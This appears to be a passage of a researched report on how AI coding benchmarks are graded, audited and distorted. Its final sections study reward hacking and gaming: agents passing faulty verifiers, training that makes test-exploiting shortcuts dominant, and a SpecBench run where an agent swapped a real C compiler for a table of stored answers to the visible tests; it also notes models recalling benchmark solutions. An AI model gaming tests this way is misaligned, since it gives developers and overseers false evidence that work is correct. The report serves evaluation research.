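The six-to-four split between Claude and DeepSeek could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all ten developers passing over GPT-4.1's program, and for six of them choosing one that passed half as many tests. They complained about GPT-4.1's unhelpful comments, chaotic structure, and settings written directly into the code. SonarQube, a program that checks code against fixed rules, underrated these problems and gave every attempt its top rating for maintainability.

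The test scores in this study are doubtful. All nine attempts failed the same two tests, possibly because the prompts were ambiguous. One prompt required a score for "each pair of species" without specifying whether to compare a species with itself. The choice of programs is also confusing. Szych and Schwerk say they showed developers each model's highest-scoring attempt, but their results list another Claude attempt that passed three tests.

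### Which qualities do tests leave out?

Some of the missing qualities would be fairly easy to check automatically, including formatting and the quality of the agent's own tests. FrontierCode checks that the agent's tests fail on the unrepaired code, as fail-to-pass tests do.

Unnecessary changes are harder to detect with tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) identifies 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches that had passed their tests. An unneeded edit gives reviewers more to read, but it won't make a test fail unless it breaks something the test covers. The study simulated a clean-up that undid an edit if the agent's tests still passed without it. This removed about 70% of the unneeded edits, but more than 40% of the edits it removed were needed, because the tests were too weak to tell the two kinds apart.

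Other qualities concern what happens when someone changes the program later. In one FrontierCode task, an agent must create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. Lu and colleagues treat this as a reason to reject the patch. The output is correct today, but if a developer later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

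No test of the program's current output can catch this fault, because both versions print the same thing. A test could change the function and check all the lines, but its author would have to foresee that change. Experienced developers routinely predict such changes, often without being able to list them in advance.

Tests also miss problems that build up over many patches. An agent that copies a function instead of reusing it may pass every test. After 20 such patches, a developer who corrects that function also has to find and correct 20 copies. Gorinova and colleagues argue that hidden tests check local behaviour and so can't show whether a change suits the design of the whole system.

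### How stable is expert judgement?

Experts disagree with each other often enough to limit how closely any automated verdict could match them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one. All five agreed on 62.4% of the patches.

Five developers can often fall short of unanimity even if each rarely disagrees with the usual view, because one dissenter is enough to break it. If each developer independently disagreed with the usual view 9% of the time, all five would agree on about 62% of patches (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). In practice, the disagreements probably cluster on difficult patches, where expert judgement matters most.

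Experts agree more closely with each other when they use the same criteria. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reviewers tend to develop their own criteria for whether a patch is valid. When pairs of reviewers followed the same written criteria, their agreement improved to a Cohen's kappa between 0.53 and 0.84. But shared criteria can lead everyone to make the same mistake, so greater agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right.

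Maintainers can also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine produced no significant improvement or made the software slower on its main workload. Nearly half of the merged changes also altered the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. For properties like speed, a good automated measurement is more trustworthy than a maintainer's approval.

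The right standard also depends on the project. METR's studies used mature projects with many contributors, which need consistent code and thorough documentation. Someone writing a small tool for personal use may reasonably accept a patch that scikit-learn's maintainers would reject.

It is therefore unreasonable to expect an automated verdict to match every decision by every expert. If all of METR's human patches were good, a perfect judge of whether they deserved merging would still have disagreed with the maintainers on 32% of them. A fairer target is the level of agreement between two experts who know the project and apply the same criteria, though this target is unsuitable for properties that can be measured directly.

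### Collecting tasks from real work

Benchmarks include few hard-to-grade tasks because expert grading is expensive. METR suggests that models trained on automatic rewards may become better at work that a machine can score than at work it can't. A benchmark of easily scored tasks would then overstate how useful the models are on other work.

One proposal is to collect hard-to-grade tasks as a by-product of ordinary engineering:

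1. Before starting a piece of work, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down briefly what they intend to do.
2. The engineer does the work as usual and saves the result.
3. An AI model turns the note into a full task description and drafts criteria for a model judge. The engineer checks both.
4. A coding agent attempts the task from the saved starting point.
5. The model judge grades the result, the engineer does, or both do.

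The engineer has just solved the problem, so they can judge another solution much faster than an outsider could. If grading an attempt takes 5% as long as the original work, the engineer can grade 20 attempts in the time it took to do the task once. They can also use their verdicts to check the model judge, and stop grading by hand if it proves reliable on that task.

This approach has some of the weaknesses of building problems backwards from finished solutions. The full description comes after the work, so it may present the engineer's own design choices as requirements. The engineer may also prefer solutions that resemble their own. And some work, such as exploratory research or deciding what to build, may still be too open-ended for even the person who did it to grade. One could test these skills indirectly by setting a larger project that requires them, but long projects are expensive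 to run.

### Grading more than the final patch

Gorinova and colleagues, who work at Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, want benchmarks to change in three ways.

On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in one harness and 79.8% in another, so a single score can't be treated as a property of the model. One proposal for distinguishing the model from the harness around it is that every submission identify its harness, environment and dataset version, and include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes.

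Gorinova and colleagues also want grading to allow for different solutions. They would replace tests taken from the developers' own fix with checks on behaviour that any good solution should satisfy, and with general design rules, such as reusing existing code where possible and following the project's conventions. If a benchmark keeps a single reference solution, it should specify which parts of that solution's behaviour are required and which are incidental.

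They worry about tests that reject good alternatives, whereas METR mostly found tests that accepted inadequate patches. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues, but the issues were well defined and had small fixes. Wrongful rejection may be a bigger problem when an agent has to design something new.

The last proposal is to test the parts of a coding system separately. If an agent fails a task that takes several hours, the final score doesn't show whether it misunderstood the request, lacked information about the project or relied on bad tests. An evaluation could check whether the agent follows a given design rule, or whether its tests detect planted bugs. For an agent that maintains a project, the evaluation could measure duplicated or unused code before and after the agent's work.

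Separate tests would add to the cost, and good parts may still work badly together, so Gorinova and colleagues would also keep the overall score. To find out which quick checks to trust, they would use slow evidence, such as whether developers later reverse a change or it causes a failure in use. This evidence is closer to what people care about, but it takes days or weeks to arrive and is often hard to trace to a single change.

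## Why do scores become harder to trust as the tasks get harder?

When coding systems failed most of a benchmark's tasks, a few badly made tasks hardly affected the result. The best systems now pass most of the tasks on older benchmarks, and researchers have responded by setting harder ones. This makes scores less reliable for three reasons:

- The answer key (the tests, reference solutions and expected values) is more often wrong, because harder problems are harder to specify and check.
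- Nobody knows how well people would do, because it costs too much to have experts spend days or weeks on each task.
- As systems improve, faults in the benchmark cause a growing share of the failures that remain.

### How faulty tasks limit a score

Suppose that the tests for 15% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution. An ideal system would then score 85%. In practice, such tests accept the reference solution but also require details that the task description leaves out, so a system that works only from the description will fail.

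If *b* is the share of tasks that are faulty in this way and *s* is a system's score, faulty tasks account for *b* / (1 − *s*) of the system's failures, and the system solves *s* / (1 − *b*) of the sound tasks. The table gives both figures for *b* = 15%.

| Score | Failures due to faulty tasks | Sound tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 24% |
| 50% | 30% | 59% |
| 70% | 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 75% | 94% |
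| 85% | 100% | 100% |

A system that scores 80% seems to fail one task in five, but it fails only about one in 17 of the sound ones.

A score above 85% would be a warning that the system had passed some tasks that nobody could pass from the description alone. It may have seen the solutions in training, found a way to cheat, or made lucky guesses. The researchers may also have overestimated the number of faulty tasks. Tests that are too weak instead raise scores by accepting wrong solutions, and no score would be high enough to reveal the problem.

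### Screening SWE-bench by hand

The history of SWE-bench shows how hard it is to remove faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes hiring 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious problem.

Developers who reviewed the tasks thought that 38.3% had an underspecified problem statement and that 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. The review eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. In one task, a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The tests required a warning with exact wording that the project's own developers had agreed on only later, in a discussion the coding system couldn't see.

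The results also suggest that harder tasks are more often faulty. The developers estimated that about 22% of the tasks, or roughly 377, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 made it into the final set of 500. This implies that about 12% of the long tasks passed the screening, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Part of the difference may come from the strict rule for removing tasks, since three reviewers can find more to object to in a long task.

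GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one, SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing hard tasks doesn't fully explain the increase.

### The tasks that models kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

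In February, OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults, despite the earlier screening:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`. The task never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used a different one would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.
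- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% rate of faulty tasks applies to the 138 tasks in OpenAI's sample, not to all 500. A good model usually fails a task whose tests reject correct solutions, so OpenAI's selection method concentrated such tasks in the sample. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, which it could hardly have done if their tests rejected most correct solutions.

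If the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 82) are faulty. The total could be higher, because tasks with weak tests are easy to pass and the audit would have missed most of them. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches suggests that weak tests are common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, which gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

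If none of the 82 tasks could be passed fairly, an ideal system would score 83.6%. A system that scored 90% would have passed at least 32 of them.

### Passing from memory

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, had tests that required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1.

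Contamination from training data is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the projects, their fixes and their release notes are all public. It helps a model most on tasks with unfair tests, because the model may remember a detail that the tests require but the description leaves out.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task to look for contamination in other models. GPT-5 knew the reference solution and had 15 turns to draw out details. Separate models judged how much the answers revealed and whether GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models under test could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini produced details of a task's description and the exact code change when given only the task's identifier.

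OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, and a model that can recall a fix when prompted may not rely on it when solving the task. Still, contamination can raise a score while faulty tests lower it. If a system passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones, its score is 80%, but it has passed 369 of the other 418 tasks, or 88%. The 80% score understates how well the system does on sound tasks and includes 31 passes that may be due to memory.

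### The same problem in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, the company published an audit of this benchmark too, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit worked as follows:

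1. An automated filter examined every task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents based on Codex investigated the flagged tasks. They could read the project's code and run the tests, and they repeated each investigation several times. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
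3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinion before looking at the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It also reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. If that is true of all 286 flagged tasks, the 37 that the engineers did not count as broken must have been close calls.

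The two reviews disagreed most about tests that are too weak. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1% (about 30). Weak tests let incomplete work pass, so the AI auditors under-reported the fault that is more dangerous for anyone relying on a passing result. They also tended to assign a single fault where the engineers saw several.

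Only the flagged tasks received a detailed review, so the audit can't show how many of the other 445 are broken. If 10% of them were, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to about 40%. Weak tests are again the most likely fault to have been missed, because the filter flags suspicious failures, and a model that passes a weak test doesn't produce one. If engineers reviewed a random sample of 100 unflagged tasks and found no faults, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unflagged tasks were broken.

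The best score is also suspiciously high. Excluding tasks whose main fault was weak tests, the AI-assisted review found about 170 broken tasks and the engineers found about 180. If no system could pass these fairly, the highest fair score would be between 75% and 77%. The model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 26 broken tasks. Some of these may have been unfair but still possible, since a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. OpenAI had also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

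### Faults first blamed on the model

Benchmark makers can easily mistake their own errors for a model's. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes ReviveBench, a set of 23 tasks in which agents revive old scientific software or build engineering and business programs from public specifications. While building and auditing it, the researchers found 28 defects in their hidden verifiers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had initially blamed the model.

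Running the reference solution through the verifier did not expose these faults, because the two often shared a mistaken assumption. The researchers found other ways to detect the faults.

One check was to solve each task by the method its specification prescribed and measure the error. It found four cases where the verifier required more accuracy than the method could deliver.

Another check was to look for models that gave the same "wrong" answer. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. But agreement between models doesn't prove they are right. In another case, four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was correct. The shape's outline crossed itself, and the benchmark had repaired it before calculating the reference area but not when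 grading the models' answers.

One of the two false acceptances led the researchers to retract their claim that passing the fluid-simulation task showed a model had written a genuine simulator. They found that a 134-line program could pass without simulating anything. It copied formulas from the specification and reported an error of zero, and the verifier accepted that figure instead of calculating the error itself. The three strongest models had written real simulators, but their scores couldn't show this.

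The 24 false rejections and two false acceptances are not a reliable guide to how common each kind of fault is, because researchers have a reason to investigate an unexpected failure but usually not an expected pass.

Specialised subjects make these mistakes easier to miss. In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) audited tests of AI-written code for quantum computers, including a benchmark of their own. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on one topic in their benchmark. The verifier checked exact quantities that the task descriptions never specified. When the researchers removed only those checks, the same programs scored 94.1%. Removing a similar check on another topic raised Astra's score from 1.2% to 92.9% and moved it from last to first among the leading models. The reference solutions had passed both versions of the verifier, so running them did not reveal the problem.

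An older quantum benchmark had 117 tasks, 17 of which no model had solved. Seefried and colleagues traced the most common failure in each of those 17 to the benchmark's own code, which tried to load software that wasn't available. They also found that the current version of the verifier loaded some tests without running them, so incorrect programs could pass.

### Do the errors cancel out?

*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) found that a benchmark's errors in failing correct programs and passing incorrect ones balanced on average, but not for individual models. The researchers had written a set of Python exercises, and one of them audited the tasks that another had written. They then regraded 1,890 existing programs with the corrected tests.

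The verdict changed for 170 programs, or 9%. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models nearly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points, which means the original tests had greatly understated how much the models differed.

These exercises were short, with reference solutions averaging about 20 lines, yet the researchers found at least one defect in 87 of the 138 they reviewed in detail. Difficulty is therefore not the only cause of faulty tasks. But a second programmer can check a 20-line exercise thoroughly in a reasonable time, and doing the same for a task that takes days is much harder.

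### Wrong answers in mathematics

Mathematics is a useful comparison because grading can be very simple. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A system submits an answer, and a program checks whether it is correct. There is no test suite that could contain arbitrary requirements.

The benchmark still contained many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it reported in June in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

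Epoch found errors in a slightly smaller share of the hardest problems. It corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the top tier (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the lower tiers (43%). However, all of these problems are hard, and reviewers may have missed more errors in the top tier.

A benchmark can avoid a faulty answer key by not using one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still unsolved in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the benchmark's makers don't need to know the answer. They tested five systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

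The method could cost $20,400 for each system tested, and someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. The supply of unsolved problems also shrinks. By the end of October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without the help of AI.

### What METR's time horizon measures

A score of 70% means little without some idea of how hard the tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which addresses this by comparing AI systems with people. It uses human working time to measure how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model can work.

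METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this works:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take 10 and 40 hours, the result is √(10 × 40) = 20 hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, with success becoming less likely as the human time increases.
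4. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a time horizon of 4 hours and β = 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 1-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

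The professionals are new to each project, so METR compares the tasks to work for a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic grading.

### Where the human comparison runs out

A time horizon is only as reliable as the tasks near the point where the curve crosses 50%, and there are few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. But the next month it reported that the best models were close to exhausting the new collection. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

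With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones are in the collection. A task that no system can pass because its verifier is faulty also distorts the result more. Three such tasks would be about 1% of 228 tasks, but nearly 10% of the 31 long ones.

The choice of curve also matters more as tasks get harder. In March, METR (2026) explained that the fitted curve is very sensitive to how models perform on easy tasks. An occasional failure on a very short task makes the curve shallower, which can lengthen the 50% time horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35%, which would reduce a 16-hour estimate to about 10 hours without any change in the model's results. METR (2026) also found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

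METR's error bars for time horizons generally extend by a factor of about two in each direction, and they have widened as the tasks have become too easy for the models. In a January note (METR, 2026), a METR researcher wrote that he had no idea whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also warned that time horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on looking at the screen than for software tasks.

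Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR needs people to complete them. Suppose a task takes 30 hours and a third of the people who try it succeed. Recording three successful times would take about nine attempts, or 270 hours of skilled work if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. For some tasks, METR already relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. The estimates may be reasonable, but a time horizon based on them compares the model with a guess about human performance.

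METR has since extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the earlier collection, though the human times for the new long tasks are again estimates.

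METR also uses much smaller sets of tasks. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) chose five, including a competition to speed up the training of a small language model. A few difficult tasks can reveal a lot about how a model works, but they give a very imprecise success rate. If a model passed four of five tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from about 30% to nearly 100%.

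### Can better benchmarks solve the problem?

Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, argue in a podcast that good benchmarks are still possible but will cost more. They think the higher cost may be worth paying because knowing what AI systems can do matters more as the systems become more powerful. Burnham suggests comparing the cost of benchmarks with AI companies' revenue, which has also grown.

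He also suggests trying a few sample tasks before spending months on a full benchmark, in case existing systems can already do them. He thinks even a benchmark that turns out to be too easy on release is useful, because it shows systems can do something people weren't sure they could.

Adamczewski's project, MirrorCode, uses existing software as the answer key. An agent gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The tasks can range from programs of about ten lines to some of the largest ever written.

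MirrorCode also shows how quickly a benchmark can become too easy. By the time of the podcast, AI systems had already solved many of its early tasks. The hardest one they could definitely complete had an original version of about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to do it without AI. MirrorCode has a reliable answer key, but nobody had timed a person doing this task, so he called his estimate extremely speculative.

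Both researchers favour having people grade work that tests can't. This used to be impractical for benchmarks with a thousand tasks. But if one attempt at a huge project costs $20,000 to run, paying an expert $2,000 to assess the result adds only 10% to the cost. Burnham points to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the usual judges graded Google's solutions anonymously, using the same process as for the students. Similar arrangements might work for academic papers or reports that senior staff already review.

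This would give up much of the speed and low cost of automated evaluation, and Burnham accepts that scores would arrive more slowly. Adamczewski also suspects that something about long, messy real-world work may be inherently difficult to turn into a benchmark. He would once have expected systems that could answer difficult science questions to have a much larger effect on the economy than they did.

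Adamczewski's rough guess is that AI doubles his speed at building benchmarks, mainly by helping with the programming. Choosing what to test is harder to delegate, and neither he nor Burnham was impressed by the tasks that AI systems proposed. Burnham thought it might take six months to three years, probably closer to three, before someone could simply ask an AI system for a benchmark on a given subject. In METR's November update, models tried to design new AI evaluations, but Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of them useful.

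## What happens when coding systems are optimised to pass the evaluation?

The error rates in the previous sections apply to a fixed collection of programs. When a coding system retries until a program passes, or trains on the verifier's verdicts, the collection shifts towards programs the verifier accepts, including incorrect ones. This can result in reward hacking, which doesn't require any intention to cheat, since picking the best-scoring of many random programs could also produce it.

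### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong programs, and a system makes 20 independent attempts at a task it can't solve. The chance that the verifier rejects all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one wrong program passes is about 64%.

Attempts by the same system are rarely independent. If all 20 make the same mistake, they all get the same verdict, and the chance of a wrong pass stays at 5%. In a less extreme case, half of a benchmark's tasks have tests that catch every wrong program, and the other half have tests that accept 10% of them. The average acceptance rate is still 5%, but 20 attempts lead to a wrong pass on 44% of the tasks. Correlated errors therefore make blind retrying less risky than the 64% calculated for independent attempts, but they offer less protection if the system can see each verdict and adjust its next attempt.

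Correlated errors also make it less useful to add more verifiers. Two verifiers that each accept 5% of wrong programs would both accept 0.25% if their errors were independent, but 5% if they always made the same errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. The share of wrong answers accepted rose slightly, from 50.7% with a single verdict to 53.4% with a majority vote over nine verdicts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, voting reduced that share by a quarter.

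Retrying can't raise the share of accepted work that is correct. For a single task, let *c* be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and *w* the chance that it is wrong and passes. If a system makes up to *N* attempts, Iyengar's formula gives the chance that it ends up with a correct program:

chance of success = [*c* / (*c* + *w*)] × [1 − (1 − *c* − *w*)^*N*]

The first factor is the share of accepted work that is correct, as in the earlier base-rate formula, and it doesn't depend on *N*. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Extra attempts therefore get more programs accepted, but the same share of them are correct.

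Over a set of tasks, the share of accepted programs that are correct falls as the system makes more attempts. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where most attempts are wrong. The table shows this for 100 hypothetical tasks. On each attempt, the system has a 50% chance of solving each of the 50 easy tasks and a 1% chance of solving each of the 50 hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and the system stops working on a task once a program is accepted.

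| Attempts allowed | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 49 | 13 | 79% |
| 20 | 54 | 32 | 63% |

Going from one attempt to 20 adds about 28 correct programs and 28 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) estimated this trade-off with models of the time, using a benchmark's basic tests as the verifier and a fuller set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

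Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs were more often wrong if they came from a weaker model. Iyengar found that wrong programs were more likely to pass if they came from a stronger model, which looks like the opposite. On one set of short exercises, the basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

The two findings are compatible because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose that the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and that all correct programs pass. With those acceptance rates, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Still, a false acceptance rate measured on one model may underestimate the rate for its successor, whose mistakes are harder to catch.

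### Training on a faulty verdict

Retrying doesn't change the model, but training can make it more likely to exploit the verifier's errors. For example, a model might tackle one kind of hard task honestly 99% of the time and take a shortcut the other 1%. Of its honest attempts, 20% are correct and pass, and the rest fail. The shortcut passes 90% of the time but is never correct. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts grows 4.5-fold per round. After five rounds, the model takes the shortcut about 95% of the time. Its pass rate has risen from 21% to 86%, while the share of its work that is correct has fallen from 20% to 1%.

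Real training is more gradual and can also improve the honest attempts. If their pass rate rose above 90% before the shortcut took over, training would favour them instead. The shortcut's advantage is therefore greatest on tasks that the model can't yet solve.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out mathematically when the reward rises while correctness falls. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They also show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect errors that the verifier accepts. In the example above, the training log would show a rising pass rate, just as it would if the model were learning to solve the tasks. They propose auditing some of the work for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted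 errors and increased correct answers with only partial audits.

Another approach treats the verifier's mistakes as random noise and adjusts the reward to compensate, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. As before, *a* is the share of wrong attempts accepted and *r* the share of correct attempts rejected. If a pass normally earns 1 and a failure 0, a simple correction is:

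corrected reward = (original reward − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

With *a* = 5% and *r* = 30%, the reward is about 1.46 for a pass and −0.08 for a failure. The average reward is then 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect verifier. Cai and colleagues report that their corrections improved models' reasoning with both artificial and real verifier errors.

But this formula assumes that every wrong attempt has the same 5% chance of passing, which no longer holds once the model has found a reliable way to exploit the verifier. A shortcut that passes 90% of the time still earns 1.46 for each pass, the same as a correct program.

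### SpecBench

SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure this problem in large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task comes with a specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the *visible tests*, which mostly check one feature at a time. The *hidden tests* combine features, as a real user would.

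For a database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. A hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification says that the features must work together, and the reference solution passes both sets. The researchers measure reward hacking as:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

In about 2,000 runs of Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, using models that included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, nearly all of the systems scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, for example, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between the two.

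Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The relationship is weak (R² = 0.21), so program size is a poor predictor of the gap in a particular run.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MMLU, an older test of general knowledge that is only a rough guide to programming ability. The models' visible scores were nearly the same, so a developer who switched to a cheaper model might not notice a loss of quality.

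Giving the agents more time to search for a better program didn't reliably close the gap either. The researchers tried one search strategy that explored several branches and developed the most promising, and two that improved a single program step by step. The typical gap never disappeared, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on.

Selecting programs by their test scores can favour a worse program, as happened in one run where an agent had to write a compiler for the C programming language. The agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it had access only to the visible score.

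An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, suggests that such failures become more common as agents take more steps. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and a hidden measure tested whether training a whole AI model also became faster. The share of tasks that showed a gain on the visible measure but none on the hidden one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

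The team also tried prompting agents to review their own work for signs of gaming. On the graphics tasks, some settings reduced the share of such failures from 78.5% to about 60%, but others did not help. On a set of algorithm problems, one version raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Gaming or ordinary incompetence?

Zhao and colleagues argue that a gap shows reward hacking because the hidden tests add no new requirements. But a system can also produce a gap without gaming the tests. Suppose every feature works alone, and any two features have a 95% chance of working together. A test that combines four features involves six pairs, so it would pass about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), which leaves a gap of 26 points.

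The main trends in SpecBench also fit this explanation. Larger programs have more parts that must work together, and weaker models are worse at designing them. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately or missed unusual cases. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts couldn't share the information that a combined query needs. Zhao and colleagues say this failure wasn't deliberate.

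Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision. Its developers hadn't used SpecBench, yet the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The test suite used during development contained only valid programs.

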